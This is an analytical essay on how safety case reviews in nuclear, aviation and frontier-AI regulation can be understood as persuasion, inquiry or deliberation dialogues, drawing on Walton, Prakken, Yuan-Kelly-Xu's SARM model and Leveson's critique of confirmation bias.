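# Safety case review as persuasion, inquiry or deliberation

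## Safety cases, their reviewers and the types of dialogue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, petrochemical works and military aircraft write safety cases to explain why the risk of operating them is acceptable. Someone else then judges whether the argument holds. Philosophers of argument would call that exchange a dialogue, and they sort dialogues into types by what the participants are trying to achieve together. A reviewer might be an opponent whom the company has to persuade, a fellow investigator of whether the system is safe, or a partner in deciding whether to switch it on. Each role calls for different questions and puts different duties on those who answer.

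### What a safety case contains

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following fixed rules of product design. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that method, because fixed rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to work out why the system is safe and to set out the reasons in a form that others can check. Buhl and colleagues propose using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

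They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In their sketch of a case for an AI system, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and if the system improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. They assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is not.

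The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, includes a specimen claim that nuclear fuel stays intact, and so holds in the radioactive products of fission, during normal operation and anticipated faults. ONR gives only the claim, so the following simple argument is invented for illustration. The cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, fails only above a certain temperature. In every anticipated fault, the cladding stays below that temperature. Therefore the fuel stays intact. Test results would support the first premise. Engineering calculations, and a report validating the computer code behind them, would support the second.

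Someone who doubts the conclusion can now see which parts of the argument to question. The tests may have used fresh cladding when the reactor's is old, or the list of anticipated faults may omit one. ONR does not require any particular notation for setting out the argument, and it tells its inspectors to concentrate on whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and when

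The proponent of a safety case is the party that presents and defends it, usually the developer or operator. In British nuclear regulation, the operator owns the case. It may use work by outside suppliers, but it needs the technical ability to understand that work, and it remains legally responsible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also regards the operator as the main user of the case, since the operating limits, maintenance and training that keep the plant safe all follow from it.

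The reviewer may be a colleague, an independent assessor or a regulator. Yuan, Kelly and Xu built a prototype program for conducting safety case reviews. Their paper, *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (2015), describes a proposing party, typically the system engineer, who asserts and defends the case, and an assessing party who attacks the arguments to uncover weaknesses. The engineer's peers and immediate superiors review the case early and often, because defects cost less to correct at that stage. At the end of the design stage, the certification authority typically has to be convinced before implementation can begin. External authorities may conduct another review before the system enters service.

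Buhl and colleagues add a third role, the decision-maker, who receives the reviewed case and chooses whether to go ahead. Inside a company, this might be senior management or the board, with separate teams writing and reviewing the case. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. An official there has to judge an argument and choose what to permit, and can easily confuse the two tasks.

Safety cases are reviewed repeatedly. ONR's guide covers the life of a nuclear facility from early design to the final clearance of the site, and the case changes over that time. At first it is largely a statement of intent: the designer identifies the main hazards, sets safety criteria and gives grounds for confidence that the plant could be built and managed safely. Before construction, the detailed design has to meet the safety objectives. Before operation, the case has to address the plant as built,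 which may differ from the drawings. Operators then revise the case as they modify equipment and learn from experience, and they periodically reassess all of it. ONR would not expect more than ten years between these reassessments without a robust justification. For AI systems, Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend a sketch during development, a full case before deployment and updates afterwards, either at regular intervals or after an event such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

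The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed fourteen service personnel, is a notorious failure in the history of safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, who chaired the independent review of the accident, published a list in 2009 of faults common to poor safety cases of the kind he had found, and ONR reproduces it for its inspectors. One fault is the habit of arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave did not use the vocabulary of dialogue types, but his complaint fits it well, since people were engaged in persuasion when they should have been engaged in inquiry. Tim Kelly, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with two others, had already warned in 2008 that the skills needed to challenge a case were too often missing.

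### Types of dialogue

That vocabulary comes mainly from the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) classifies the major types of dialogue by three features: the starting situation, each participant's goal, and the goal of the dialogue as a whole, which the participants share. The individual and shared goals can differ considerably. In a negotiation, for example, each side wants the best terms for itself, while both want a deal.

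Walton and Krabbe recognised six types of dialogue. Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons proposed a seventh, discovery, in 2001. Walton revised the list after that addition, and the table follows his revised version, given in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

| Type | Starting situation | Each participant's goal | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
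| Inquiry | Need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | Get what one most wants | Reach a settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | One party needs information | Acquire or give information | Exchange information |
| Deliberation | A dilemma, or a choice about what to do | Fit one's own aims and plans together with the others' | Settle on the best option open to the group |
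| Eristic | Hostility between the parties | Attack the opponent in words | Bring the underlying grievance into the open |
| Discovery (added 2001) | Need to explain some facts | Find and defend a suitable hypothesis | Choose the best hypothesis for testing |

Most of these types of dialogue occur around a safety case. An assessor who asks which version of a computer code produced a result is seeking information. An operator and a regulator haggling over the deadline for a repair are negotiating. Discovery is close to what engineers do when they try to think of hazards nobody has listed yet, and McBurney and Parsons intended their model for identifying risks when knowledge is spread among several participants. People in an inquiry know from the start which statement they have to prove or disprove, whereas in discovery that statement may emerge only as they talk. Eristic dialogue, from the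 Greek word for strife, is quarrelling, and bad review meetings can turn into it.

The entries have changed slightly over the years. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reproduce the table from the 1995 book, in which inquiry starts from "general ignorance" and aims at growth of knowledge and agreement. In Walton's later table, inquiry starts from a need for proof. The later wording suits safety cases better, because a company that has written several hundred pages about its own reactor already knows a lot about it but may still lack proof that it is safe.

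Walton calls the types of dialogue normative models. They set out how each kind of conversation should go to reach its goal, and he does not expect real exchanges to match them exactly. Walton and Macagno likewise note that one conversation can mix several types. A committee meeting, for example, is mainly deliberation, but its members may also argue, inquire, bargain and quarrel before they reach a decision.

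A mismatch between a dialogue model and a real conversation can be informative. Walton describes research by Giulia Lamiani and colleagues (2017), who compared a model of deliberation with 30 consultations between doctors and patients with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. They found at least one deliberation in 80 per cent of the consultations. In some of these, the doctor and patient had skipped the opening or closing of the dialogue, which the researchers treated as something for doctors to improve rather than as evidence against the model. Similarly, someone who calls safety case review a persuasion dialogue may be describing how reviewers behave or recommending rules they should follow. The typology was built for recommending rules, and a claim about how reviewers behave needs observation to support it.

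### Stages, commitments and burdens of proof

Walton represents a dialogue as an ordered triple {O, A, C}, consisting of an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. In the opening stage, the participants settle the type of dialogue, who takes part, and their individual and shared goals. In the argumentation stage, they make the moves that the rules for that type of dialogue allow, such as asserting, questioning and challenging. In the closing stage, they establish the outcome.

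ONR's indicative timetable for a ten-yearly review can be read in these terms, although ONR does not use them. The opening comes about two years before submission, when the operator produces a plan and may discuss with ONR the scope of the work and what ONR expects. The operator then submits its review. If ONR chooses to assess it, ONR gives its findings about nine months later, and the operator responds with a programme of work. The exchange closes about a year after submission, when ONR confirms its view and its regulatory intentions. The fit is loose in one respect, because the timetable does not require the two sides to agree on whether they are going to argue, investigate or decide together. They could therefore complete the review with different ideas about which of these they were doing.

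A commitment is a statement that a participant has publicly accepted and can be held to. The notion goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, and it depends on what people have said or conceded in the dialogue, not on their private beliefs. If an operator's engineer tells the assessor that the cladding stays below its failure temperature in every anticipated fault, the operator is committed to that statement even if the engineer doubts it. The assessor can ask for support, or draw consequences from the statement that the operator will not like. Yuan, Kelly and Xu include a commitment store, which records who has accepted what, among the basic elements of a dialogue system. Walton and Macagno note that commitments differ in negotiation, where a party commits itself to concessions of goods or services and need not assert that anything is true.

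A party can be held to its commitments. A burden of proof is a named party's duty to support a named claim to a stated standard. Walton defines the global burden of proof as a set {P, T, S}, where P is the set of participants, T is the ultimate statement at issue, which a designated participant has to prove or cast into doubt, and S is the standard of proof, meaning how strong the support must be for the proof to succeed. A dialogue has a global burden only if it has a T. When there is a global burden, the participants set it at the opening stage and use it at the closing stage to judge whether a side has succeeded.

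The AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues can be put in this form. P contains the developer and the reviewer, and the developer has the burden of proof because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. T is the claim that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That number is part of T and sets how safe the system has to be. S is the standard of proof, which sets how well T has to be supported. The two requirements are independent, so a developer could offer flimsy support for a very strict safety target.

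Courts have names for different values of S. Most civil cases require only that a statement be more likely true than not, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Frontier AI had no settled equivalent when Buhl and colleagues wrote, and they listed the standard for an adequate safety case among the unsolved problems. Without an agreed S, a review can go on for a long time, because the reviewer can always ask for more evidence and the proponent can always reply that there is enough.

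The local burden of proof attaches to a single move. In one of Walton and Krabbe's formal systems, a party whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it in the next move. Local burdens pass back and forth between the parties. If the assessor in the fuel example asserts that nobody has validated the computer code for old fuel, the operator may ask what supports that, and the assessor then has the local burden. The global burden stays with the operator, who must still show that the fuel stays intact even if the assessor's point fails.

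Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) have questioned whether persuasion dialogues need local burdens. They accept a burden of proof for each side's main thesis but see little use in one for every claim along the way. A party that fails to answer a challenge risks failing to persuade, but in their view that risk lies outside the dialogue and is not a burden of proof in the ordinary sense. Walton grants that they have a point, but replies that an audience such as a judge or jury can tell more easily which side has the better argument if each side has to answer challenges as they come. His reply also applies to safety cases whenever a board or a senior official will decide based on the exchange between the proponent and the reviewer. It is weaker for an early review between two engineers with no audience.

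### One safety case, several dialogues

A safety case does not determine which type of dialogue its readers should have about it. Suppose the assessor of the fuel argument objects that accepting it would encourage other operators to submit thinner cases. This is a reasonable worry about consequences if the two sides are deliberating over whether to approve the plant, but it is irrelevant if they are trying to establish whether the fuel stays intact, because the effect on other operators has no bearing on the temperature of the cladding. Walton and Macagno make the general point that reasoning from consequences is typical of deliberation and negotiation but becomes a fallacy when used to support a viewpoint in a persuasion dialogue.

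The assessor might instead base an objection on a figure that the operator conceded earlier but neither of them has checked. This is fair under Walton's account of persuasion, in which each side argues from what the other has accepted. In a strict inquiry they would have to check the figure first, because participants may draw conclusions only from premises that they can firmly accept as true or false. Both examples extend Walton's definitions to safety review, and the document and the assessor are the same in each. Yuan, Kelly and Xu treat review chiefly as persuasion, supported by information-seeking, but a review can also change type partway through, sometimes without anyone mentioning it. Which type of dialogue should a safety case review be, and how does that affect what a reviewer may challenge and who has to reply?

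## Review as persuasion between opposed parties

An operator wants its regulator to accept that a plant is safe, and the regulator will not accept this just because the operator says so, so the operator seems to be trying to persuade it. Yuan, Kelly and Xu based both a classification and a computer program on that observation in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*. Whether they were right depends on what persuasion requires of each party and on whether operators and reviewers start out opposed.

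### Rational persuasion and the safe car

Walton is concerned with persuasion by argument, which he calls rational persuasion. On his definition, one party, *a*, rationally persuades another, *b*, to accept a claim *C* if and only if:

1. *b* does not accept *C*;
2. *a* presents an argument for *C* with premises P1, P2, …, Pn;
3. *b* accepts all of those premises; and
4. the argument is valid by the criteria that the parties set at the opening stage.

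When all four conditions hold, *b* is rationally obliged to accept *C* unless *b* can offer further arguments against it. Whether *b* may still offer them depends on whether the dialogue has reached its closing stage.

Walton's illustration is a conversation about a car, adapted from Henry Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*. Paul thinks his car is safe, and Olga asks him why. He answers that it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but denies that this makes the car safe. The first three conditions now hold, but the fourth fails because Olga rejects the step from the airbag to the car's safety. Prakken points out that Paul is arguably relying on an unstated generalisation, that cars with airbags are usually safe. If Paul had stated it as a premise, Olga could have rejected it under the third condition instead. Safety engineers have a practical reason to write such generalisations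 down, because a reviewer can then say exactly what she does not believe.

Paul now asks why the airbag does not make his car safe, so Olga has to give an argument too. She cites newspaper reports of airbags inflating without cause. Paul accepts that the newspapers printed this but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Prakken calls this reply an undercutting argument, because it attacks the step from the premises to the conclusion. Olga then offers a rebutting argument, which is one that supports the opposite conclusion. She argues that the car is unsafe because its maximum speed is very high.

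In Prakken's original, Paul then admits that he was wrong. In Walton's version, he instead cites a consumer magazine that rates this type of car as safe and argues that rapid acceleration sometimes lets a driver avoid an accident. Walton shows only the argumentation stage, which ends without either party having persuaded the other.

An assessor reading the previous section's argument about nuclear fuel could make the same moves. She might accept every test result on the cladding but deny that tests on fresh cladding support a conclusion about old cladding. The operator would then have met the third condition but not the fourth. The parties would also need to agree beforehand on what "valid" means, because no finite set of tests can rule out every failure and a safety argument is seldom a strict deduction.

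The third condition requires *b* to accept the premises, but the premises need not be true. If the operator and the assessor both trust the same mistaken table of material properties, the operator can rationally persuade the assessor that the fuel stays intact when it does not.

### Doubting a claim and denying it

Olga begins by doubting that the car is safe and later asserts that it is not. Prakken reports that Walton and Krabbe allow three points of view towards a proposition: positive, negative and doubtful. They reserve the word "dispute" for a persuasion dialogue in which one party holds a positive view of a single proposition and the other holds a negative view of it. A believer and a doubter can therefore have a persuasion dialogue without having a dispute.

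Questioning a claim and denying it carry different burdens. Under the rules that Prakken finds generally accepted in the literature, speakers commit themselves to the claims they make, but not to anything by asking "why?" Olga could keep asking Paul why his car is safe without having to argue for anything herself. Once she says that an airbag does not make the car safe, he can ask for her reasons.

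A doubter can also win without showing that the claim is false. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the parties' own final commitments settle the result. The proponent wins if every party to the disagreement ends up committed to the claim, and the doubter wins if none of them does. When Paul gives in, he drops "my car is safe" from his commitments but does not commit himself to "my car is not safe", so Olga wins although nobody has established that the car is dangerous.

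Persuasion suits safety review rather well. If a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, a reviewer can refuse to accept the case without proving that an accident will happen. She may still argue that the system is unsafe. Telling an engineer "this pump will flood" is more useful than asking "why do you think the pump will work?", but a reviewer who makes that claim should expect the engineer to ask how she knows.

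### The argument for classing review as persuasion

Yuan, Kelly and Xu compare the features of a safety argument review with Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue. Their reasoning comes down to these steps:

1. The proponent and the reviewer start with conflicting opinions of the safety argument.
2. Each tries to change the other's mind. The proponent tries to convince the reviewer that the argument is sound, and the reviewer may try to convince the proponent that a counter-argument succeeds or that the case has weaknesses.
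3. The purpose of the review is for both to reach a shared position on the strength of the argument.
4. Persuasion dialogues start from a conflict of opinion and seek to resolve it.

They conclude that persuasion is instrumental in reviews, especially when the reviewer is criticising the argument. This conclusion is fairly modest, and they allow for other types of dialogue. They add information-seeking because a reviewer may need facts that the document leaves out. They also say that inquiry could take place, because the reviewer may need to verify that the argument fully represents what the proponent is obliged to make known. But the only types of dialogue in their requirements for a model of review are persuasion and information-seeking. They do not explain why they left out inquiry, and they never consider whether any part of a review might be deliberation.

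They may have been influenced by a division they take from Krabbe, who counts persuasion, negotiation and quarrelling as argumentative and the other three types as non-argumentative, even though those contain reasoning. Anyone looking for a model of *argument* review would naturally start with the argumentative types.

They also require the model to be asymmetric, with different moves for the two parties, because the proponent proposes arguments and answers criticism while the reviewer only criticises. This accurately describes many reviews. Unequal roles are compatible with persuasion, but they lend little support to classifying review as persuasion, because persuasion can be symmetrical, as it is when Paul starts questioning Olga, and information-seeking is asymmetric by nature.

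The paper also quotes a 2004 British defence standard, 00-56, which called for people to challenge and try to refute the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the life of the system. The standard also required a documented search for counter-evidence as part of safety management. This is good support for the view that safety cases need to be attacked, but weaker support for the view that they need two opposed parties, since the operator's own staff could conduct the search.

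### The moves in the review model

Yuan, Kelly and Xu examined five existing dialogue models and found drawbacks in each, such as complicated rules, specialised vocabulary or too little support for seeking information. They combined parts of several into a new one, the safety argument review model (SARM).

In SARM, the proponent draws the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming safety arguments. A claim appears as a rectangle, and the proponent breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. A strategy explains how the proponent has broken a claim down, for instance by dealing with one hazard at a time. The diagram can also include context, justifications and assumptions. An arrow between two elements shows either that one supports the other or that it provides context for it.

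The reviewer then makes as many moves as she likes. The proponent must respond to each move, by adding to the argument or withdrawing parts of it, before the reviewer's next turn. The cycle continues until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proponent withdraws, though the participants can agree on a maximum number of rounds.

A challenge, in the broad sense, is any move that calls on a party to support, revise or withdraw part of its case. SARM has a narrower move of the same name, which only asks "why?", and "bare challenge" is a clearer term for it. The reviewer has six moves:

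| Move | What the reviewer does | What she may target | Replies open to the proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Argues for the opposite of a claim | Claims | Withdraw the claim, or defend it |
| Resolution demand | Asks the proponent to resolve an apparent conflict | Two or more of the proponent's commitments | Withdraw one of them, or justify the inconsistency |
| Bare challenge | Asks "why?" | Claims, strategies, evidence and links | Give a reason, or withdraw |
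| Question | Asks whether something is so | Any element or link | Assert it, assert its opposite, or withdraw |
| Query | Asks an open question, such as "what?" or "how?" | Any element or link | Supply a claim, context or assumption |
| Comment | Makes a remark that fits none of the other moves | Any element or link | Add any kind of element, or comment in return |

In one example from Yuan, Kelly and Xu's program, the proponent argues that extensive testing shows no occurrence of a certain hazard, and the reviewer attaches a counter-argument that an accident database does show it. Elsewhere the reviewer asks a question, whether the analyst is experienced, and makes a challenge without a counter-argument, asking why she should believe that another hazard is properly addressed.

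In Walton's persuasion dialogue, each party argues from the other's commitments. SARM has only one commitment store, the proponent's. The program lets a reviewer mark an element as accepted, but the published rules include no such move. Under those rules, the proponent has no record of what the reviewer has granted and so cannot easily tell whether Walton's third condition holds.

The reviewer also has an advantage that Olga did not have. In SARM, she can argue that a claim is false without taking on a commitment, and the proponent cannot ask "why?" in return. He can only defend his claim or give it up. Denying a claim therefore carries no more obligation than doubting it. This may be deliberate, since the operator has the burden of proof, but it makes it harder for the operator to expose a bad objection.

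### Assumptions and alternatives

Under SARM's rules, a reviewer may question an assumption but may not make a bare challenge to it or offer a counter-argument. For example, if an operator assumes that river water entering the cooling system never exceeds a certain temperature, the reviewer can ask whether this is true, but she cannot directly ask why anyone should believe it or use a record of hot summers to argue that it is false.

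The reviewer can get round this restriction more easily than it first appears. If the proponent answers her question by asserting that the water never exceeds that temperature, the answer counts as a claim under the rules, and she can challenge it or argue against it on her next turn. She can also issue a resolution demand if the assumption conflicts with something else in the case, or ask why the assumption is relevant to the claim it accompanies. Yuan, Kelly and Xu do not discuss these moves. They cite Tim Kelly's view that a successful review needs someone to challenge and critique the assumptions made, and they describe the program as offering a "challenge" option on any element of the diagram, so the written rules and the program seem to differ.

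Persuasion does not require the restriction. A party that has to be persuaded must be able to reject a premise, and in the systems Prakken surveys, "why?" is a typical reply to any premise of an argument. His general framework does allow for knowledge that nobody may dispute during the dialogue, such as the relevant law in a court case. But in SARM the proponent alone introduces assumptions, and could win the dialogue very easily if calling a premise an assumption put it beyond dispute. The restriction more likely comes from the notation, which defines an assumption as a statement that its author has intentionally left unsupported. Asking the author for support might then seem pointless. It would be better to ask why it is acceptable to leave the statement unsupported.

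SARM also has no move for proposing another course of action. A reviewer who thinks the operator should fit a second pump, or run the plant at reduced power for a year, can say so in a comment. The proponent has to respond but can do so with another comment, and the rules never require anyone to compare the reviewer's alternative with the original proposal.

Walton holds that the topic of a persuasion dialogue is fixed at the opening stage. Classifying review as persuasion therefore explains why a proposal for a different plant, however sensible, is off topic if the topic is whether the plant as designed is safe enough. But whether an alternative is relevant also depends on how the claim is worded. British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. If the operator's main claim is that it has done this, a reviewer who describes a cheap second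 pump is arguing directly that the claim is false, and she can enter this in SARM as a counter-argument. People can also persuade each other about what to do, so a designer could add a move for proposing alternatives to a persuasion model, although the classification alone gives no reason to include one.

### What the evaluation tested

The program went through three versions at the University of York. Four safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction assessed the usability of the first. Students on a master's course built the second, and comments on that version shaped the third.

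Two safety engineers and two usability experts tried the latest version of the program. The engineers worked separately, for about an hour each, on tasks that ran from creating a safety case to completing its review. Both finished without difficulty and spoke well of the program. One liked seeing the current status of the dialogue, and the other liked the record of exchanges between proponent and reviewer. The usability experts carried out five small tasks and were not allowed to ask questions. At each step they considered whether they knew what to do, could see how to do it and could tell whether it had worked. These two experts then rated the program in a questionnaire, from 0 (very poor design) to 5 (perfect). Their average score was 4.3, and every criterion scored between 4 and 5.

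Yuan, Kelly and Xu present these results as positive evidence that the program and the model are usable, which is reasonable for so small a trial. They did not compare the program with an ordinary review meeting or count the flaws that reviewers found. They acknowledge that a suitable model cannot guarantee good review arguments, because these depend largely on the participants' skill. The trial also had no opposed parties, since each engineer acted as proponent and reviewer in turn. Nobody had to persuade anyone who disagreed, so the trial did not test the claim that reviews are persuasion dialogues.

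### Whether the parties start opposed

Yuan, Kelly and Xu overstate the matter when they write as if the two sides always begin in conflict. In ordinary reviews, a regulator opening a safety case for the first time may have no opinion of it, and a colleague of the designer may already think the design is safe. With the colleague, Walton's first condition fails and there is nothing to persuade her of.

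A weaker version of their premise still holds, because one party's doubt is enough for a persuasion dialogue, and an institution can assign a reviewer the role of doubter whatever she privately thinks. A rule that systems count as unsafe until shown otherwise in effect gives her that role. Without such a rule, a reviewer with no opinion looks more like Prakken's third party, who is neutral towards the topic, as a judge is supposed to be.

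The premise about mutual acceptance fits some reviews better than others. Two engineers reviewing a draft probably want to end up agreeing. But a certification authority can refuse approval while the operator remains convinced of its case, and SARM itself allows a review to end in rejection. Prakken contrasts pure persuasion with conflict resolution, in which something other than the parties' own views can decide the outcome. For example, a court may convict a defendant who maintains his innocence throughout. Certification is similar, except that the authority may be both the doubter and the judge.

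A successful review also often ends with a changed design, whereas Prakken's two-party persuasion dialogues are zero-sum games in which the winner keeps its original point of view. When an operator moves a pump above the flood level and the reviewer then accepts the case, both have changed position, although strictly the case now describes a different plant.

### Confirmation bias and the opposed reviewer

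A more serious objection is that the task of persuading biases the proponent. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks the trouble begins with that aim. People tend to look for evidence that confirms the goal they have set themselves and to interpret what they find in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In the slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson reasons that engineers who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and that such evidence can always be produced, whether the system is safe or not.

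She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument that they are safe. She prefers methods that start from the ways a system could become dangerous. In the same slides, she reports using one such method to look for ways a new American missile defence system might launch inadvertently. The assessment found so many that it delayed deployment and testing for six months, and in many of them every component was operating exactly as intended. However, she is reporting on her own method, and she does not say what a safety case for the same system had missed.

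Researchers who favour safety cases take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's list of problems echoes what Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

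In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contribution to a mailing list for system safety engineers, the practitioner Tracy White (2014) concedes that a safety case author sets out to argue that a system is safe and will seek evidence for that claim, but asks whether this is confirmation bias. It need not be, since anyone defending a claim has to gather support for it. The danger is that the author does not also look for evidence against it.

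The usual reply to Leveson is that the reviewer supplies the opposition that the author lacks. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts her point about confirmation bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore petroleum regimes place so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thinks she pays too little attention to the regulator's part. He also quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Vectra also reported that, for some companies, preparing the case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Wilkinson worked on the British regime as a regulator and led the development of Australia's national offshore authority, so he is well informed but also has an interest in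 the answer. He gives no measurement of how much bias a regulator's challenge removes, and he grants that major accidents are too rare to settle such questions easily.

If he is right, the opposition in a persuasion dialogue is a safeguard, and the operator may be partial as long as someone competent is trying to defeat its argument. But in a 2014 thread on the same mailing list, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson wrote that the United States would struggle to find regulators able to evaluate such arguments, or the money to employ enough of them. Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for an environmental control system in an underground rail network, had argued in the same thread that every regime is open to confirmation bias, because the developer always gives evidence to a regulator and can be selective about the facts. Leveson answered that the bias does not arise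 when a company follows a prescribed process, because the company does not have to choose what information to give the regulator. This does not rebut Chambers's earlier point that a developer can produce beautiful paperwork for a test that revealed very little.

The bias might also spread to the reviewer. Andrew Rae, in the same thread, understood Leveson to suggest that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be an adversary. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if so, the engineers who check designs in civil aviation were not badly affected. Nobody in the exchange had data, but Rae's worry is plausible because the reviewer usually begins with a document the proponent has organised.

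SARM has a version of this problem. Most of the reviewer's moves attach to something in the proponent's diagram, and a hazard the proponent overlooked does not appear there. The reviewer can still raise it, for instance as a counter-argument to the main claim or by asking why the list of hazards should be considered complete. She is more likely to do so if she has drawn up her own list of hazards before reading the case, or has tried to build the best argument she can that the system is unsafe.

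Even a hostile, well-prepared reviewer depends on the operator for much of what she knows. In Walton's account of persuasion dialogue, a participant presents only information that helps to prove her own thesis or disprove her opponent's. An operator following that norm could leave out an embarrassing test result without breaking any rule of the dialogue. Information-seeking helps if the reviewer thinks to ask about the test. Otherwise, she needs the operator to have a duty to disclose it, which must come from the law or the terms of the review.

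## Review as a joint inquiry into whether the system is safe

If a safety case review were an inquiry, the operator and the regulator would try to find out together whether a plant is safe, rather than argue against each other. Neither would have a reason to withhold an embarrassing test result, because both would want to know what it meant. A British defence standard and several safety engineers have asked for something close to this, usually without using the word "inquiry".

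### Strict inquiry

In the strict form of inquiry that Walton describes, the participants fix a statement at the opening stage and work together to prove or disprove it. They have equal roles, and everyone gathers evidence, whichever way it points, whereas a persuasion dialogue can put the burden of proof on one side alone. The standard of proof is very high, and the participants have to consider all the relevant evidence before they finish.

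Suppose the statement is that a reactor's fuel stays intact in every anticipated fault. The participants may prove it, disprove it by finding a fault in which the cladding overheats, or establish that the evidence cannot settle the matter, perhaps because nobody has tested cladding as old as the reactor's. Walton counts this last result as a proper conclusion, provided that the participants have tried exhaustively to collect the evidence. An engineer learns more from it than from a doubter's victory in a persuasion dialogue, because the doubter wins whether the cladding is weak or merely untested, and the engineer needs to know which it is to decide whether to redesign the cladding or test it.

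In an inquiry, once participants accept a statement, they must keep it until the closing stage, a property Walton calls cumulativeness. Persuasion normally lets people take back what they have said, and obliges them to when someone shows that it is false. Strict inquiry avoids retractions as far as possible, because its purpose is to settle the question so firmly that nobody will need to reopen it. Walton compares it with what Aristotle called a demonstration, in which the premises must be better known than the conclusion, which rules out circular arguments. An operator could not dismiss a hazard by assuming the plant is safe and then count the dismissal as evidence that the plant is safe.

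Few safety reviews could meet this standard. Safety arguments mostly make their conclusions probable, not certain. Walton reports that many people identify cumulativeness with the ideal of building all knowledge on secure foundations, an ideal the philosopher Stephen Toulmin attacked in the 1950s. Toulmin's account of argument underlies the notations that engineers now use for safety cases. Walton therefore treats strict inquiry as one end of a spectrum. Where people disagree and the facts are uncertain, cumulativeness fails, but the participants can still co-operate.

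### Pooling what each party knows

In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter offer a weaker model for two computer agents. They had medicine in mind, where several professionals each know something about a patient and their knowledge is often incomplete or contradictory. The agents can start from uncertain beliefs, each ranked by how far to trust it, so an established clinical guideline can outrank a small trial. An argument ranks only as high as its least trusted belief.

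Black and Hunter judge the result of an inquiry between two agents, whose sets of beliefs are Σ₁ and Σ₂, by comparing it with what a single agent would conclude from the union, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.

Suppose the operator knows that the cladding has been in the reactor for twenty years, and the assessor knows from another plant that cladding of that age fails at a lower temperature than fresh cladding. By combining what they know, they can conclude that the reactor's cladding will fail at a lower temperature than tests on fresh samples suggest, which neither could conclude alone. Black and Hunter call the search for such a joint argument an argument inquiry.

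The agents hold a warrant inquiry to settle whether an argument survives objections. They build a tree with that argument at the root and attach each counter-argument to the argument it attacks. If the operator's argument that the fuel stays intact is at the root, the assessor's argument about old cladding attacks it. If the operator also has good results from tests on twenty-year-old samples, those could be used to attack the assessor's argument in turn, and the root argument might stand.

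Black and Hunter prove that their warrant inquiries are sound and complete by this benchmark. Soundness means that if the two agents uphold the argument at the root, the single agent would too. Completeness means that if the single agent would uphold it, the two agents will too. The proof holds however the beliefs are divided between the two agents, but it assumes that each agent puts forward every argument that would change the tree.

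The benchmark depends on what the participants believe, so neither pooling their beliefs nor persuasion will reveal a mistake they share.

Inquiry allows nearly the same moves as persuasion. Black and Hunter note that Prakken's system for persuasion produces dialogues very similar to inquiries, and they say the difference lies in how participants choose their moves. A persuader may withhold knowledge that would help the other side, whereas an inquirer shares it. A regulator therefore cannot turn a review into an inquiry just by redesigning the comment form.

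The rule on who can attack an argument may still need to change. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) notes that participants in a persuasion dialogue cannot attack their own arguments and argues that an inquiry should let them. SARM, the persuasion-based review model from the previous section, lets only the reviewer make attacking moves. An engineer who discovers a flaw in her own case can withdraw a claim when the reviewer challenges it, but she has no move for raising the flaw herself.

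### Hazards that nobody has listed

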